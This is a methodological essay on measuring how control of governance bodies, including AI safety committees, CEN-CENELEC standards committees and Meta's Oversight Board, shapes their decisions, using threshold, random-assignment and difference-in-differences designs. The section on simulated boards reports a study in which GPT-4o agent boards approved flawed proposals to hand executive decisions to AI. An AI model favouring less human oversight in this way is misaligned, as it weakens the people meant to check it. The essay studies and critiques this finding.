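The power of a study is its chance of finding a statistically significant result when the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. If a researcher compares approval rates on the two sides of a cutoff, the smallest difference the study can reliably detect is roughly

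smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √[2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

where p is the overall approval rate and n is the number of decisions on each side. The 2.8 is the usual significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors plus 0.84, the extra distance that gives an 80 per cent chance of getting there.

With 50 decisions on each side of the threshold and half of them approvals, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect is 28 percentage points. If control raised approvals from 40 to 60 per cent, a large change, the study would miss it about half the time. The last column of the table shows the result when the researcher fits a straight line on each side, as a regression discontinuity design normally requires.

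| Decisions on each side | Comparing averages | Comparing fitted lines at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63 points | more than 100 points |
| 50 | 28 points | 56 points |
| 200 | 14 points | 28 points |
| 390 | 10 points | 20 points |
| 1,570 | 5 points | 10 points |

The formula is rough for samples as small as ten. Fitting lines doubles the smallest detectable effect because the researcher reads each line at its end, where its estimate is least precise. If cases are weighted equally and spread evenly across the bandwidth, the standard error there is twice that of a plain average. With triangular weights, it is about 2.2 times as large.

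Bodies that approve nearly everything are no easier to study. A researcher would need nearly 400 decisions on each side of the threshold to tell a 98 per cent approval rate from 100 per cent. A company that released ten models a year would take about forty years to produce enough decisions for one side.

Splitting the data makes the estimates less precise. McGrath and Ryan found that a majority in a US state's lower chamber gave a party 8.9 extra percentage points of committee seats. For upper chambers alone the estimate was 6.6 points, but the bias-corrected interval ran from about −3 to 14.5, so the upper-chamber bonus could be zero or larger than the lower-chamber one.

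Pooling many bodies helps most. It can also help to measure days of delay instead of a yes-or-no outcome, or to adjust for factors known before the decision, such as a model's test results. If these factors explain half the variation in outcomes, the detectable difference falls by about 30 per cent, from 28 points to 20.

### Many decisions by the same people

Fifty decisions hold much less information if two boards made twenty-five each. The decisions within a board's term share the same directors, the same chief executive and the same competitors, so they tend to go the same way for reasons unrelated to control. Statisticians adjust for this with the formula

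effective number of decisions = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where m is the number of decisions per term and ρ is the correlation between decisions in the same term. With 25 decisions per term and a correlation of 0.2, fifty decisions are worth 50 ÷ 5.8, or about nine. The smallest detectable difference rises from 28 points to 67, even before any line-fitting.

Collecting more decisions from the same two terms hardly helps. If the correlation between decisions in the same term is 0.2, a term gives no more information than five independent decisions (1 ÷ ρ), however many the board makes. Detecting a 10-point effect would take about 90 terms on each side.

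A researcher can check for this problem by averaging the decisions within each term and re-estimating the effect with each average as one observation. If the standard error rises sharply, the first analysis counted the same information many times. McGrath and Ryan had data on 31,699 state committees, but a party wins or loses its majority in a whole chamber at once, so they averaged the committees by chamber and year from the start. With about 26 committees per chamber, that left roughly 1,200 observations. Even these are not fully independent, because a majority usually lasts at least two years.

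### A majority brings more than votes

A group that wins a majority may also get the chair, authority over the staff, earlier access to documents and the right to set the agenda. Researchers call this a compound treatment, and a threshold study can estimate only the joint effect of everything that changes at the cutoff. That is enough if the question is what happens when a group takes over, but it is much less useful to a regulator who is considering requiring independent majorities on AI safety committees while letting the company choose the chair and employ the staff.

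Alpino and Crispino, in *The role of majority status in close election studies*, point out a less obvious version of the problem in close elections for single seats. When a Democrat narrowly beats a Republican for a US House seat, the result determines both the member's party and whether the member is in the majority. A well-known 2004 study by Lee and colleagues used close races to learn how a member's party affects voting, but Democrats controlled the House after every election in its final sample, so the study could not distinguish the effect of party from the effect of majority status. Alpino and Crispino had to add the 1946 election to separate them.

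They also simulated a chamber of 601 districts in which being a Democrat raised the outcome by 0.3 and belonging to the majority raised it by another 0.3. If Democrats hold the chamber nine times out of ten, a narrowly elected Democrat is in the majority 90 per cent of the time and a narrowly elected Republican 10 per cent. The plain comparison then gives roughly

0.3 + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.54

which is nearly twice the true effect of party. If Democrats hold it one time in ten, the same comparison gives about 0.06, and only an even split gives 0.3. Controlling for majority status and for the year worked well in all their simulated samples. This needs at least some years with each party in charge. It also gives only an average, because nobody can observe a Democrat in the majority of a Republican chamber.

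The same thing could happen in a study of standards groups that elect their chairs. If companies already supply most members in nearly every group, a company candidate who narrowly wins the chair also has a friendly majority, while a rival who narrowly wins does not. The estimated effect of the chair would then include the effect of the majority.

Tied state chambers help to separate the effects of a majority's formal powers from those of its members' views. One extra seat turns a tie into a majority but hardly changes the mix of opinions in the chamber. McGrath and Ryan found that committees lean towards the larger party only when it has that seat, so the likely cause is the power that comes with majority status. Tied parties share power under rules that differ from state to state, but McGrath and Ryan think the details are unimportant because either side can vote down a lopsided arrangement.

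Their comparison of chamber rules is even more useful. The majority got no discernible bonus in states that require committees to mirror the chamber's makeup. The whole effect came from chambers where the majority could assign committee seats freely. A researcher studying AI bodies could make a similar comparison by reading each charter, listing what a new majority gains, and comparing bodies where it gains the chair with bodies where it doesn't.

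### Control that doesn't follow the seat count

Sometimes the group with most of the seats is not in charge. In 2012, eight Democrats in the New York State Senate joined the Republicans in a governing coalition. The Democrats had a nominal majority, but the Republicans controlled the chamber and, by anecdotal accounts, got the better committee seats.

Cases like this shrink the estimated effect. If the seat count gives the wrong answer for 10 per cent of the cases on each side of the cutoff, the study will find only 80 per cent of the true effect, and will need about 56 per cent more cases to detect it. A researcher who knows who really had control can correct the estimate with what is usually called a fuzzy regression discontinuity design:

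effect of actual control = jump in decisions at the cutoff ÷ jump in the share of cases where the group has actual control

If approvals jump by 8 points at the cutoff, and the share of bodies the group really controls jumps from 10 to 90 per cent, the effect of actual control is 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 points. Dividing by 0.8 assumes that crossing the cutoff affects approvals only by giving the group control, so the correction fails if a nominal majority gets the chair even when it can't win votes.

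Bodies that work by consensus, as JTC 21 does, may have no cutoff. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. Someone has to judge which interests are important and when opposition is sustained, and researchers can't plot either as a number.

Other bodies can also overrule the one whose votes the researcher has counted, or influence its drafts before it votes. Even after the European Commission has cited a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation. The Commission also receives committee drafts before the national bodies vote on them. If drafters have already met its objections, standards that narrowly pass may differ little from those that narrowly fail.

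The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee JTC 21, have also limited its choices. On 30 September 2025 they postponed all new projects unrelated to the Commission's AI request until the requested standards had completed public enquiry, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). No majority in JTC 21 could have started such a project in the meantime.

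A safety committee inside a company may depend on the company for its information. If staff run the tests, write the summary and recommend release, independent members may approve the same models that insiders would have approved. A study would then find that an independent majority had no effect, though the same majority might decide differently if it had its own testers. Researchers should therefore record who prepared the evidence for each decision as well as who voted on it.

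A researcher can check for all of these problems at once by plotting how often the group wins disputes against its share of the seats. If it already wins nine disputes out of ten with 40 per cent of the seats, a comparison at 50 per cent will find very little difference, and the researcher should look for whatever changed at a lower share.

### When the deciding vote disappears

On 14–16 October 2025 the CEN and CENELEC technical boards agreed that the JTC 21 standards requested by the Commission for the AI Act could be published without the formal vote that normally follows a favourable enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes this as an exceptional and temporary measure, intended to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. The boards also asked for a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six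 of the most delayed drafts, which the announcement doesn't name.

The rules already allowed this for drafts that needed no technical changes, so the change was that comments would wait for the next edition of the standard. Some of the committee's experts objected, and its chair took account of their concerns in a plan for carrying out the decisions.

EN 18286, the quality-management standard, was the first requested draft to reach this point, and the shortcut did not apply. The working group had agreed the text unanimously on 14 October, but at the enquiry, which closed in January 2026, the draft fell short on both the number of national members in favour and the share of population they represented (ETUC, *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2026). National bodies and others sent in 1,288 comments, and the group set aside five days in London in March to discuss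 the proposed responses. The revised text then went to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence*. It passed that month (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026).

Other requested drafts entered enquiry after EN 18286. The cybersecurity draft entered on 7 May, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, and the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight on 28 May, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. The enquiry on the risk-management draft ran until the end of July, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. Under the October decision, any of these drafts with a favourable result could go straight to publication. A draft with an unfavourable result would have to follow the same route as EN 18286.

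This would badly distort a study built on formal votes. If seven of ten drafts were approved at enquiry and skipped the formal vote, only the other three would have formal votes, and those three would all be contentious and rewritten since the first vote. Comparing them with the formal votes of earlier years would mix the effect of the new rules with the effect of a change in the kind of draft that reaches a formal vote.

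Studying the enquiry vote instead would not show the effect of controlling the committee. A draft must pass both the member test and the population test, so the researcher can use the smaller margin as its score. A draft that clears the first by 3 points and the second by 1 has a score of 1. But a draft that narrowly wins is published more or less unchanged, while one that narrowly loses is revised and voted on again. Any difference between the published texts would therefore show the effect of that revision.

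The meaning of a vote may also have changed. National bodies can only approve, disapprove or abstain. Before the October decision, a body that liked most of a draft could approve it and expect the committee to deal with its comments. Under the decision, a favourable result might postpone those comments until the next edition, so voting no became the surer way to get changes. Some bodies may have voted against EN 18286 for this reason, since its enquiry opened after the boards had announced the shortcut. Outsiders can't check this without the voting report. Pooling enquiry votes from before and after October 2025 would treat them as the same measure of opposition, which they may not be.

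### Slim majorities and secure ones

Close cases can be a poor guide to the rest because a group with a bare majority may behave differently from one with seats to spare. Part of the reason is arithmetic. If each member of a group on a seven-seat board votes with the group nine times out of ten, independently of the others, and everyone outside the group always votes against it, the group wins about 66% of majority votes with four seats and about 92% with five.

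| Seats the group holds out of seven | Chance that it wins a vote |
|---|---|
| 4 | 66 per cent |
| 5 | 92 per cent |
| 6 | 98 per cent |

A group with a bare majority of four seats needs every member's vote, so each member can bargain for concessions. A study of one-seat majorities would therefore understate what a secure majority could do. This problem doesn't apply to the founders' 50.1 per cent of the votes at Anthropic, because they normally cast the whole share one way.

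Slim majorities can also produce larger effects than secure ones. McGrath and Ryan suggest that a dominant party may not need to pack committees to get the laws it wants, and may avoid doing so for fear of a backlash. A party that leads by one seat has more need for the extra committee seats. The 8.5-point bonus McGrath and Ryan report could therefore overstate the bonus that a party with 70 per cent of the seats would take.

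McGrath and Ryan respond to the complaint about local results by noting, correctly, that ordinary regression estimates also rest more heavily on some cases than on others. They list the states that contribute most to their estimates, which is good practice, but neither makes the result general. This limitation matters less when the body of interest itself has a slim majority. Anthropic's Trust can elect at most four of seven directors, so evidence from bare majorities would be more relevant to it than evidence from safe ones.

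### Deciding whether to attempt a threshold study

A researcher can settle most of these matters before collecting any outcomes, by answering the following questions in order.

1. Does a recorded vote or seat count decide who controls the body? If members settle things by consensus, or an outside authority has the last word, a threshold study is the wrong tool.
2. Did the voting rule stay the same throughout the period? If not, analyse each period separately or drop one.
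3. What else changes hands at the cutoff? If the chair, staff or agenda comes with the majority, either accept the joint effect as the estimand or find bodies where they come apart.
4. Could anybody have arranged the close results? If so, expect a range of possible effects at best.
5. How many separate terms of control lie near the cutoff on each side? Work out the smallest detectable effect from that number, not from the number of decisions, and stop if it is implausibly large.
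6. Would a finding about bare majorities help with the body in question? If that body has one group firmly in charge, it may not.

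## Random assignment, rotation and experiments with committees

Some bodies assign members to cases by random draw or a fixed calendar. On the US federal appeals courts, three judges from a larger court hear most appeals, and many of the courts describe the selection as random. If it is, panels with Democratic and Republican majorities hear the same mix of cases, apart from chance differences, so a researcher can compare their decisions directly.

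Random assignment gives a better comparison than close votes, partly because nobody can influence a draw by campaigning. Researchers can use every case, not only those near a cutoff, so they don't have to fit lines on either side of it and need about a quarter as many decisions to detect the same effect. Membership also changes from case to case instead of every few years, so a single court provides hundreds of separate draws. The comparison includes ordinary cases as well as the most closely fought ones.

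The majority on a randomly assigned panel controls only one case. It can't hire staff, choose the next case or change the rules. Random panels therefore show how votes and discussion affect decisions, but not what a group could do with years in charge.

### Checking that the draw was random

Chilton and Levy (2015), in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, tested an assumption researchers had made for decades, that judges are assigned to appeals court panels at random. They examined more than 10,000 panels from twelve courts between 2008 and 2013. They then simulated over a billion panels by drawing from the judges who actually sat, and compared the number of Republican appointees on the real and simulated panels.

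Suppose a court has six Democratic and six Republican appointees and draws panels of three at random. Of the 220 possible panels, 40 (18 per cent) consist of appointees of one party, so about 36 of 200 panels should be single-party. If only 10 are, the court is probably mixing the parties on purpose or following a rule that has the same effect.

Several of the real courts failed the test. Chilton and Levy estimated that chance would produce such strong evidence against randomness only about 3 per cent of the time. They did not suspect impropriety, because courts have to work around holidays, conflicts of interest and the preferences of semi-retired judges. Levy also interviewed 35 judges and senior administrators at five of the courts and called strictly random selection a myth, according to the abstract quoted in *Are panels really random?* (2017).

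Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Cohen (2024), in *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, cites Chilton and Levy's work as support for treating assignment as random, on the grounds that the departures are small and unrelated to what researchers study. But Chilton and Levy wrote that researchers should rethink their reliance on the assumption and that some existing results may need another look.

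Non-random assignment biases the comparison only if it matches particular judges with particular kinds of case. A judge who never sits in August causes no bias if August's appeals are like any others. Deliberately steering cases to certain judges is much worse. Wiggin and Dana's *How Fair Are Appellate Panel Selections* reports that in the 1960s Elbert Tuttle, chief judge of the Fifth Circuit, arranged for at least two liberal judges to sit on each panel so that the court would carry out the Supreme Court's desegregation rulings. A researcher who pooled those cases with the rest would attribute to the liberal judges outcomes that the Supreme Court's rulings had already made likely.

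Members can also trade places after the draw. *Racial Diversity and Judicial Influence on Appellate Courts* (Kastellec) notes that some appeals courts allow this. If judges swap out of cases they find awkward, the final panels are no longer random, but the original draw still is. The researcher should therefore compare cases by the panel first drawn, even if other judges decided them. If trades undid a tenth of the intended difference between panels, dividing the estimated effect by 0.9 corrects for them, as in a fuzzy regression discontinuity design.

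Even a fair draw assigns panels at random only within one court over one period. Erikson (2022), in *Appellate court assignments as a natural experiment*, argues that researchers lose the benefit of random assignment unless they restrict which panels they compare. Suppose two courts each hear 100 discrimination cases. Plaintiffs win 30 per cent of the time in the first court and 50 per cent in the second, whether or not the panel includes a woman. Panels include a woman in 20 of the first court's cases and 80 of the second's. Pooling the courts gives plaintiffs a 46 per cent success rate before panels with a woman and 34 per cent before the others, a 12-point gap that comes entirely from the difference between the courts.

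The researcher also has to include every case that was randomly assigned. Appeals panels decide which of their opinions to publish, so a study of published opinions leaves out cases for reasons that may depend on which judges were on the panel. Cohen studied both published and unpublished decisions and found that the judges' parties made a similar proportional difference in each group.

### What one different member changes

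*Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman, 2004) examined 4,958 published decisions in 13 contested areas of law, including abortion, affirmative action and environmental regulation. Judges' votes depended on their colleagues about as much as on the party of the president who had appointed them. In the areas where the parties differed, Republican appointees cast a liberal vote 30 per cent of the time when sitting with two other Republican appointees and 44 per cent of the time when sitting with two Democratic appointees. The latter rate was almost the same as the 45 per cent for Democratic appointees sitting with two Republican appointees.

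This pattern could arise because the lone judge finds the others persuasive, thinks a dissent isn't worth the trouble, or trades a vote for a milder opinion. Votes alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. The effect varied by subject. In abortion and death penalty cases, judges voted along party lines regardless of who sat with them, and in criminal appeals neither their own party nor their colleagues' made much difference.

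A member's sex can also matter. *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging* (Boyd, Epstein and Martin, 2010) compared otherwise similar judges in 13 areas of law and found a consistent difference only in sex discrimination cases. Men were about 10 percentage points less likely than women to side with the person alleging discrimination, but they were significantly more likely to do so when a woman sat on the panel with them. Kastellec estimates that effect on male colleagues at about 13 points.

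Kastellec found a larger effect in 182 affirmative action cases from 1971 to 2008. Panels without a black judge upheld the programme about 53 per cent of the time, and panels with at least one upheld it in 27 of 30 cases. After adjustment for party, court and other factors, having a black colleague raised the chance that another judge would vote to uphold by 25 to 30 percentage points. Agreement with a liberal colleague probably doesn't explain this, because one nonblack Democratic appointee had almost no effect on two Republican appointees. But the result rests on 18 black judges, nearly all of them Democratic appointees, and only 30 cases with a black judge on the panel. In *Trading Diversity?*, Copus, Hübert and Pellaton criticise this line of research for using few judges and cases.

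New members don't always persuade their colleagues to vote with them. *Does the Gender Composition of Scientific Committees Matter?* (Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva, 2017) examines about 100,000 applications for professorships in Italy and Spain, where officials drew some 8,000 evaluators at random. Adding women to a committee increased neither the number nor the quality of the women who qualified. Individual voting reports suggested that female evaluators were not significantly more favourable to female candidates, and that male evaluators became less favourable to them once a woman joined the committee. Some evaluators resigned after the draw, so the study compared the committees as first drawn.

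An independent expert on an AI safety committee might similarly make the other members more careful, or might make them less careful because they rely on the expert to be cautious. A researcher who records only how the expert votes would miss both effects.

### One more member or a majority

Changing one member can also change which group has the majority. The second column of the table gives the share of panels that reached a liberal decision in Sunstein and colleagues' data. The third and fourth columns give the share calculated for judges who vote independently of one another. The third uses the average rate of liberal votes for each party's appointees, which is 51 per cent for Democratic appointees and 38 per cent for Republican ones. The fourth assumes rates much further apart, at 90 and 10 per cent.

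| Democratic appointees on the panel | Actual liberal decisions | Independent votes, 51 and 38 per cent | Independent votes, 90 and 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 per cent | 32 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 1 | 39 per cent | 38 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 2 | 50 per cent | 45 per cent | 83 per cent |
| 3 | 61 per cent | 51 per cent | 97 per cent |

The Democratic appointees gain a majority when their number rises from one to two, and liberal decisions then rise by 11 points. But they also rise by 11 points when a third joins, although two were already enough to win every vote. Some of the increase at the majority is therefore just the effect of having one more member. A rough way to remove it is to subtract the average of the steps on either side:

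extra effect of the majority = 11 − (5 + 11) ÷ 2 = 3 points

The standard error of this figure is probably at least 3 points, so the extra effect could easily be zero.

Cohen's much larger dataset has no sign of an extra jump when Democratic appointees gain a majority on the panel. In about 553,000 cases between parties of unequal power, such as a prisoner and a prison authority, the weaker party won 13 per cent of the time before three Republican appointees. One Democratic appointee raised that chance by 9 per cent of its starting value, two by 26 per cent and three by 53 per cent. The successive increases are 9, 17 and 27 percentage points of that starting value, and the second, which comes with the majority, is slightly below the average of the other two.

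The last two columns suggest why. When the groups' views overlap as much as these judges' do, the majority seat matters about as much as any other. When their views are far apart, the majority seat adds 66 points, compared with 14 for each of the other seats. Researchers can sometimes use members' votes or public statements to infer how far apart two groups are. Judges are a loose comparison for a bloc, since they have life tenure and don't answer to the president who appointed them.

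### The Federal Reserve's rotating votes

A fixed calendar can replace a random draw if nobody can adjust it to suit a particular decision. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, has twelve votes. Seven belong to the Federal Reserve's governors and one to the president of its New York bank. The presidents of the other eleven regional banks share the remaining four, taking one-year turns in an order fixed by law. In 2026 these four votes went to Cleveland, Philadelphia, Dallas and Minneapolis.

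In *Identification of Systematic Monetary Policy* (2023), Lukas Hack, Klodiana Istrefi and Matthias Meier used this rotation to study whether the committee's leaning affects the economy. They counted the "hawks", who worry most about inflation, and the "doves", who worry most about unemployment. Simply comparing hawkish years with dovish ones would mislead, because US presidents choose governors with the state of the economy in mind. The rotation changes the leaning for a reason unrelated to the economy, so they used it as an instrument.

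An instrument is something that changes the cause under study, has no connection with the other influences on the outcome, and affects the outcome only through that cause. The basic calculation is a ratio:

effect of the leaning = change in the outcome due to the rotation ÷ change in the leaning due to the rotation

Suppose each hawk scores 1 and each dove −1, and the committee's leaning is the average score of its twelve voters. If two hawks replace two doves in January, the leaning rises by 4 ÷ 12, or 0.33. If the committee then raises interest rates by 0.1 percentage points more than it otherwise would in response to a given rise in inflation, a one-unit rise in leaning adds 0.1 ÷ 0.33, or 0.3 percentage points, to the increase.

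Hack and colleagues estimated that an extra dollar of government spending raised national output by two to three dollars when the committee was dovish and reduced it when the committee was hawkish, presumably because a hawkish committee raises interest rates to offset the spending. These effects are large for this kind of research, and four votes out of twelve have a limited effect on the committee's leaning. When an instrument has a small effect on the cause, the ratio's small denominator magnifies any error in the numerator.

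The rotation has the unusual advantage of changing who votes without changing who is in the room, because regional presidents without a vote still attend the meetings and speak, whereas random court panels change both. However, the rotating members hold only a third of the votes, so the rotation can change the committee's balance but can't give them control.

Anthropic's trustees also serve one-year terms that end on a schedule, but they elect their own successors, so a researcher couldn't use their turnover in the same way.

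### Meta's Oversight Board

Of the bodies technology companies have set up, Meta's Oversight Board works most like an appeals court. It decides whether Meta was right to remove or leave up individual posts. Yoshino and Lemos, who are both members of the board, report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026) that it has issued more than 200 decisions, which bind Meta on the posts concerned. It has also made more than 300 recommendations, and by the board's own count Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of them in whole or in part.

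Under the Board's rules at launch, a five-member panel prepares each standard decision. At least one member must come from the region the post concerns, and the panel must include both men and women. Members are otherwise meant to be assigned at random. The Board publishes its reasoning, any minority views and Meta's response, but not the names of the panel's members.

Without the panel members' names, outsiders can't study these cases the way they study appeals courts. The Board has good reason to withhold the names, since some members could face harassment or pressure from governments. It could still give researchers coded lists that show each panel's mix of backgrounds without identifying its members. With 200 decisions split evenly between two kinds of panel, a study could reliably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points in how often they overturned Meta. Detecting a smaller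 difference would take more cases, especially because researchers would have to compare panels within regions.

A majority of the whole Board must also approve each panel's decision. That probably makes the panels' decisions more alike, because members who expect an objection will write with it in mind. Comparing panels would therefore show how membership affects decisions under supervision, and a supervised panel has less power than one with full control.

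Yoshino and Lemos urge AI companies to create independent bodies that publish reasoned decisions and whose members serve fixed, staggered terms. Such a body would be much easier to study if it also recorded who sat on each case and how they were chosen, and later released those records.

### Committees in the laboratory

Experimenters can assign voting rules at random, which real boards rarely allow. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey (2000) had groups of three or six people decide between two possibilities, like a jury deciding between guilt and innocence. Each person received a private clue that was sometimes wrong, and the group decided by majority or by unanimity.

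Under unanimity, many people voted to "convict" even though their own clue pointed to innocence. This can be reasonable, because when conviction needs every vote, one person's vote matters only if everyone else has voted to convict, and in that case the others' clues probably point to guilt. Game theorists had predicted that such voting would make unanimous juries convict more innocent people than juries using majority rule, but groups in the experiment made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity.

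Discussion seems to matter more than the formal voting rule. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011), Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv had groups decide by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. Decisions differed clearly between the rules when members couldn't communicate, but were much more similar when they could talk first. So if the members of an AI committee talk openly, giving one group the power to block decisions might change the outcomes less than you would expect from the voting rule alone.

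Requiring unanimity may not delay decisions. Alan Blinder and John Morgan (2005), in *Are Two Heads Better than One?*, asked groups of students to set interest rates in a simulated economy, among other tasks. Groups that needed unanimity took no longer, on average, than groups that decided by majority.

Participants in these experiments earn small sums, usually don't know one another and face no consequences after the session ends. A company director may fear losing a seat or being sued, or may own shares worth millions. An experimenter could imitate some of this by paying three members of a five-person group whenever a product is released and the other two only when it proves safe. The payments would create a real majority bloc, and the experimenter could randomly choose which side has the majority. This would test how voting rules and incentives work, but the size of the effect wouldn't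 carry over to a board.

### Simulated boards

Language models make it easy to put the same proposals to many simulated boards. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to simulate company boards. Each board had five AI agents that decided by majority vote and received the same instructions about their attitude to AI. One board trusted AI, another was sceptical and wanted human oversight, a third was neutral, and a fourth consisted of generalists who never mentioned AI.

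GPT-4o also wrote the proposals. Some were sound, and others had a fatal flaw, such as inconsistent arithmetic or a breach of regulations. Some would have handed executive decisions to AI agents, while others concerned ordinary operations. Each board saw every proposal twice, once labelled as coming from a human and once as coming from an AI, for a total of 154 votes per board. Every board received the same written analysis from an AI adviser.

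| Board's attitude to AI | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 97.5 per cent | 86.5 per cent |
| Neutral | 100 per cent | 77.0 per cent |
| Generalist | 97.5 per cent | 51.4 per cent |
| Sceptical | 97.5 per cent | 14.9 per cent |

The boards agreed almost completely on sound proposals but differed greatly on flawed ones. The trusting board approved every flawed proposal to delegate decisions to AI. An average over all decisions would have hidden much of this difference, so a study of human boards should probably also separate doubtful proposals from the rest.

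The percentages look more precise than they are. The 86.5 and 14.9 per cent correspond to 64 and 11 approvals out of 74 votes, but those votes concerned only 37 different flawed proposals. The five agents on each board were also copies of one model with the same instructions, so their votes were far from independent. The instructions nearly determined the answer, since the sceptical agents were told that human oversight is "non-negotiable" and then had to vote on proposals that would reduce it.

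The study compared boards whose agents all shared one attitude, so it did not measure the effect of a majority. Researchers could measure that effect by running boards with zero to five sceptical agents and checking whether approval of flawed proposals falls most sharply between two and three sceptics.

A simulation can have the same matter decided with and without a group in control, which no study of people can do. That makes it useful for finding the kinds of proposal where membership affects the decision and for testing a coding scheme before applying it to real minutes. But Mao and colleagues didn't compare their agents with human directors, and they describe the agents as tools for comparison, not faithful models of people. Real directors have loyalties, reputations and legal duties, and they change their minds in conversation. The 72-point gap between simulated boards is a reason to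 look for a gap between human boards, but it isn't an estimate of that gap's size.

### A rotation for an AI committee

An AI company or standards organisation could build a fair comparison into its procedures. Suppose a company's safety committee has six independent members and six with ties to the company, and meets in panels of five. A public draw assigns four of eight review sessions to panels with three independent members and the other four to panels with two. The same non-voting chair runs every session, so the chair doesn't change with the majority.

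Most importantly, the company should submit the complete file for each session before the panel is drawn, because staff who know which panel will sit could delay a risky model or soften a request. Members shouldn't trade places, and if one falls ill, the next name on a list drawn in advance should replace them. The committee should record every file submitted, including any the company later withdraws, and specify the main outcome measure in advance.

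Randomisation inference suits such a small study. It asks how often a result this large would arise if control had made no difference and the draw had simply turned out another way. There are 70 ways to choose four sessions out of eight:

8! ÷ (4! × 4!) = 70

Suppose the outcome is the number of conditions each panel attaches to a release. The panels with an independent majority attach 6, 5, 4 and 3 conditions, and the others attach 4, 2, 2 and 1. The averages are 4.5 and 2.25, a gap of 2.25. If membership made no difference, each panel would have attached the same number of conditions under any draw, so the researcher can work out the gap for all 70 possible draws. Three of them give a gap of at least 2.25, so the one-sided p-value is 3/70, or about 4 per cent.

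The smallest p-value this design can produce is 1/70, or 1.4 per cent, when the independent panels have the four highest numbers. The test is much weaker with a yes-or-no outcome. If the independent panels refused three releases out of four and the others refused none, five of the 70 draws would give a gap that large, for a p-value of 7 per cent. Even with a numerical outcome, the effect would need to be about twice the usual variation between sessions for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

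The draw might also give one kind of panel most of the later sessions, when the models are more powerful. The committee could prevent this by pairing neighbouring sessions and randomly choosing one session in each pair to have the independent majority. But eight sessions in four pairs allow only 16 draws, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or 6 per cent. Ten sessions in five pairs would lower it to 3 per cent.

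A company might reasonably refuse to assign control over a dangerous release at random. It could instead let its normal committee make every decision and give the same file to a second panel, with a different majority, for a non-binding vote. The company would then have two verdicts on every model, although the second panel might be bolder because its vote doesn't count.

Two panels with the same kind of membership would still sometimes disagree. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about accepting 43 of them (26 per cent). The company would therefore need some sessions in which both panels had the same balance of members, to learn how often panels disagree when control doesn't differ.

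## Comparing decisions before and after control changes

Most AI governance bodies will never draw their members by lot, but control over them does change now and then, and the dates are often public. A researcher can then compare a body's decisions before the change with its decisions afterwards. Other things will have changed too, so the researcher also measures how similar bodies moved over the same period and subtracts that. Economists call this difference-in-differences:

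effect = (changed body after − changed body before) − (comparison bodies after − comparison bodies before)

The table gives invented approval rates, in per cent, for a body that one group took over and for several bodies whose control stayed the same.

| Year | Body whose control changed | Comparison bodies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third before the change | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Second before | 88 | 78 | 10 |
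| Last before | 86 | 76 | 10 |
| First after | 78 | 74 | 4 |
| Second after | 70 | 72 | −2 |
| Third after | 68 | 70 | −2 |

The changed body's average fell from 88 to 72 per cent, a drop of 16 points. The comparison bodies' average fell from 78 to 72 per cent, a drop of 6 points, so the estimated effect of the change in control is −10 points. Comparing only the three later years, when both averages were 72 per cent, would have suggested that control made no difference.

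Subtracting removes differences between the bodies that stay constant, such as one company having more cautious founders than another, but not differences that grow or shrink. The method therefore needs the parallel-trends assumption, which is that if control had not changed, the changed body's average would have moved by as much as the comparison bodies' average did. Researchers can't check this for the years after the change, because they never see what the body would have decided without it.

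Trends that are parallel in absolute terms may not be parallel in percentage terms. Suppose rivals' average delay before releasing a model rises from 10 days to 20, while the delay at a company under new control rises from 30 to 50. The company's delay rose by 10 days more than its rivals' did, so the new controllers appear to have lengthened it. But the rivals' delay doubled, and the company's would have reached 60 days if it had doubled too, so by this measure they appear to have shortened it. The four numbers are consistent with both readings, so the researcher has to argue for one, preferably before seeing the result.

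### Following the gap year by year

An event study does the same subtraction for each year separately, usually measuring each year's gap against the gap in the last year before the change. In the table this gives 0, 0 and 0 before the change and −6, −12 and −12 after it. The zeros show that the two lines had been moving together, which is reassuring. The later figures show that the effect took a year to build up, which the average of −10 does not show.

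Suppose that the changed body had approved 94, 90 and 86 per cent in the three earlier years. Its gap with the others would have been 14, 12 and 10 points, already narrowing by 2 points a year. Plain difference-in-differences gives an effect of −12 points. If the gap would have kept narrowing at that rate without a change of control, it would have been 8, 6 and 4 points in the three later years, and the average effect is only −6 points.

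A researcher can't know that the narrowing would have continued. *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) proposes reporting a range instead of a single estimate. One version assumes that the lines would have drifted apart no faster after the change than they ever did before it. With a drift of at most 2 points a year, the first-year effect of −6 lies between −8 and −4, and the third-year effect of −12 between −18 and −6. The range widens each year because the possible drift accumulates.

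Three flat years before a change in control are also only limited evidence that there was no earlier trend. *Pretest with Caution* (Roth, 2022) used simulations based on published event studies to show that the usual tests often miss earlier trends large enough to distort the result. AI governance bodies have short histories and make few decisions a year, so these tests could easily miss a real trend.

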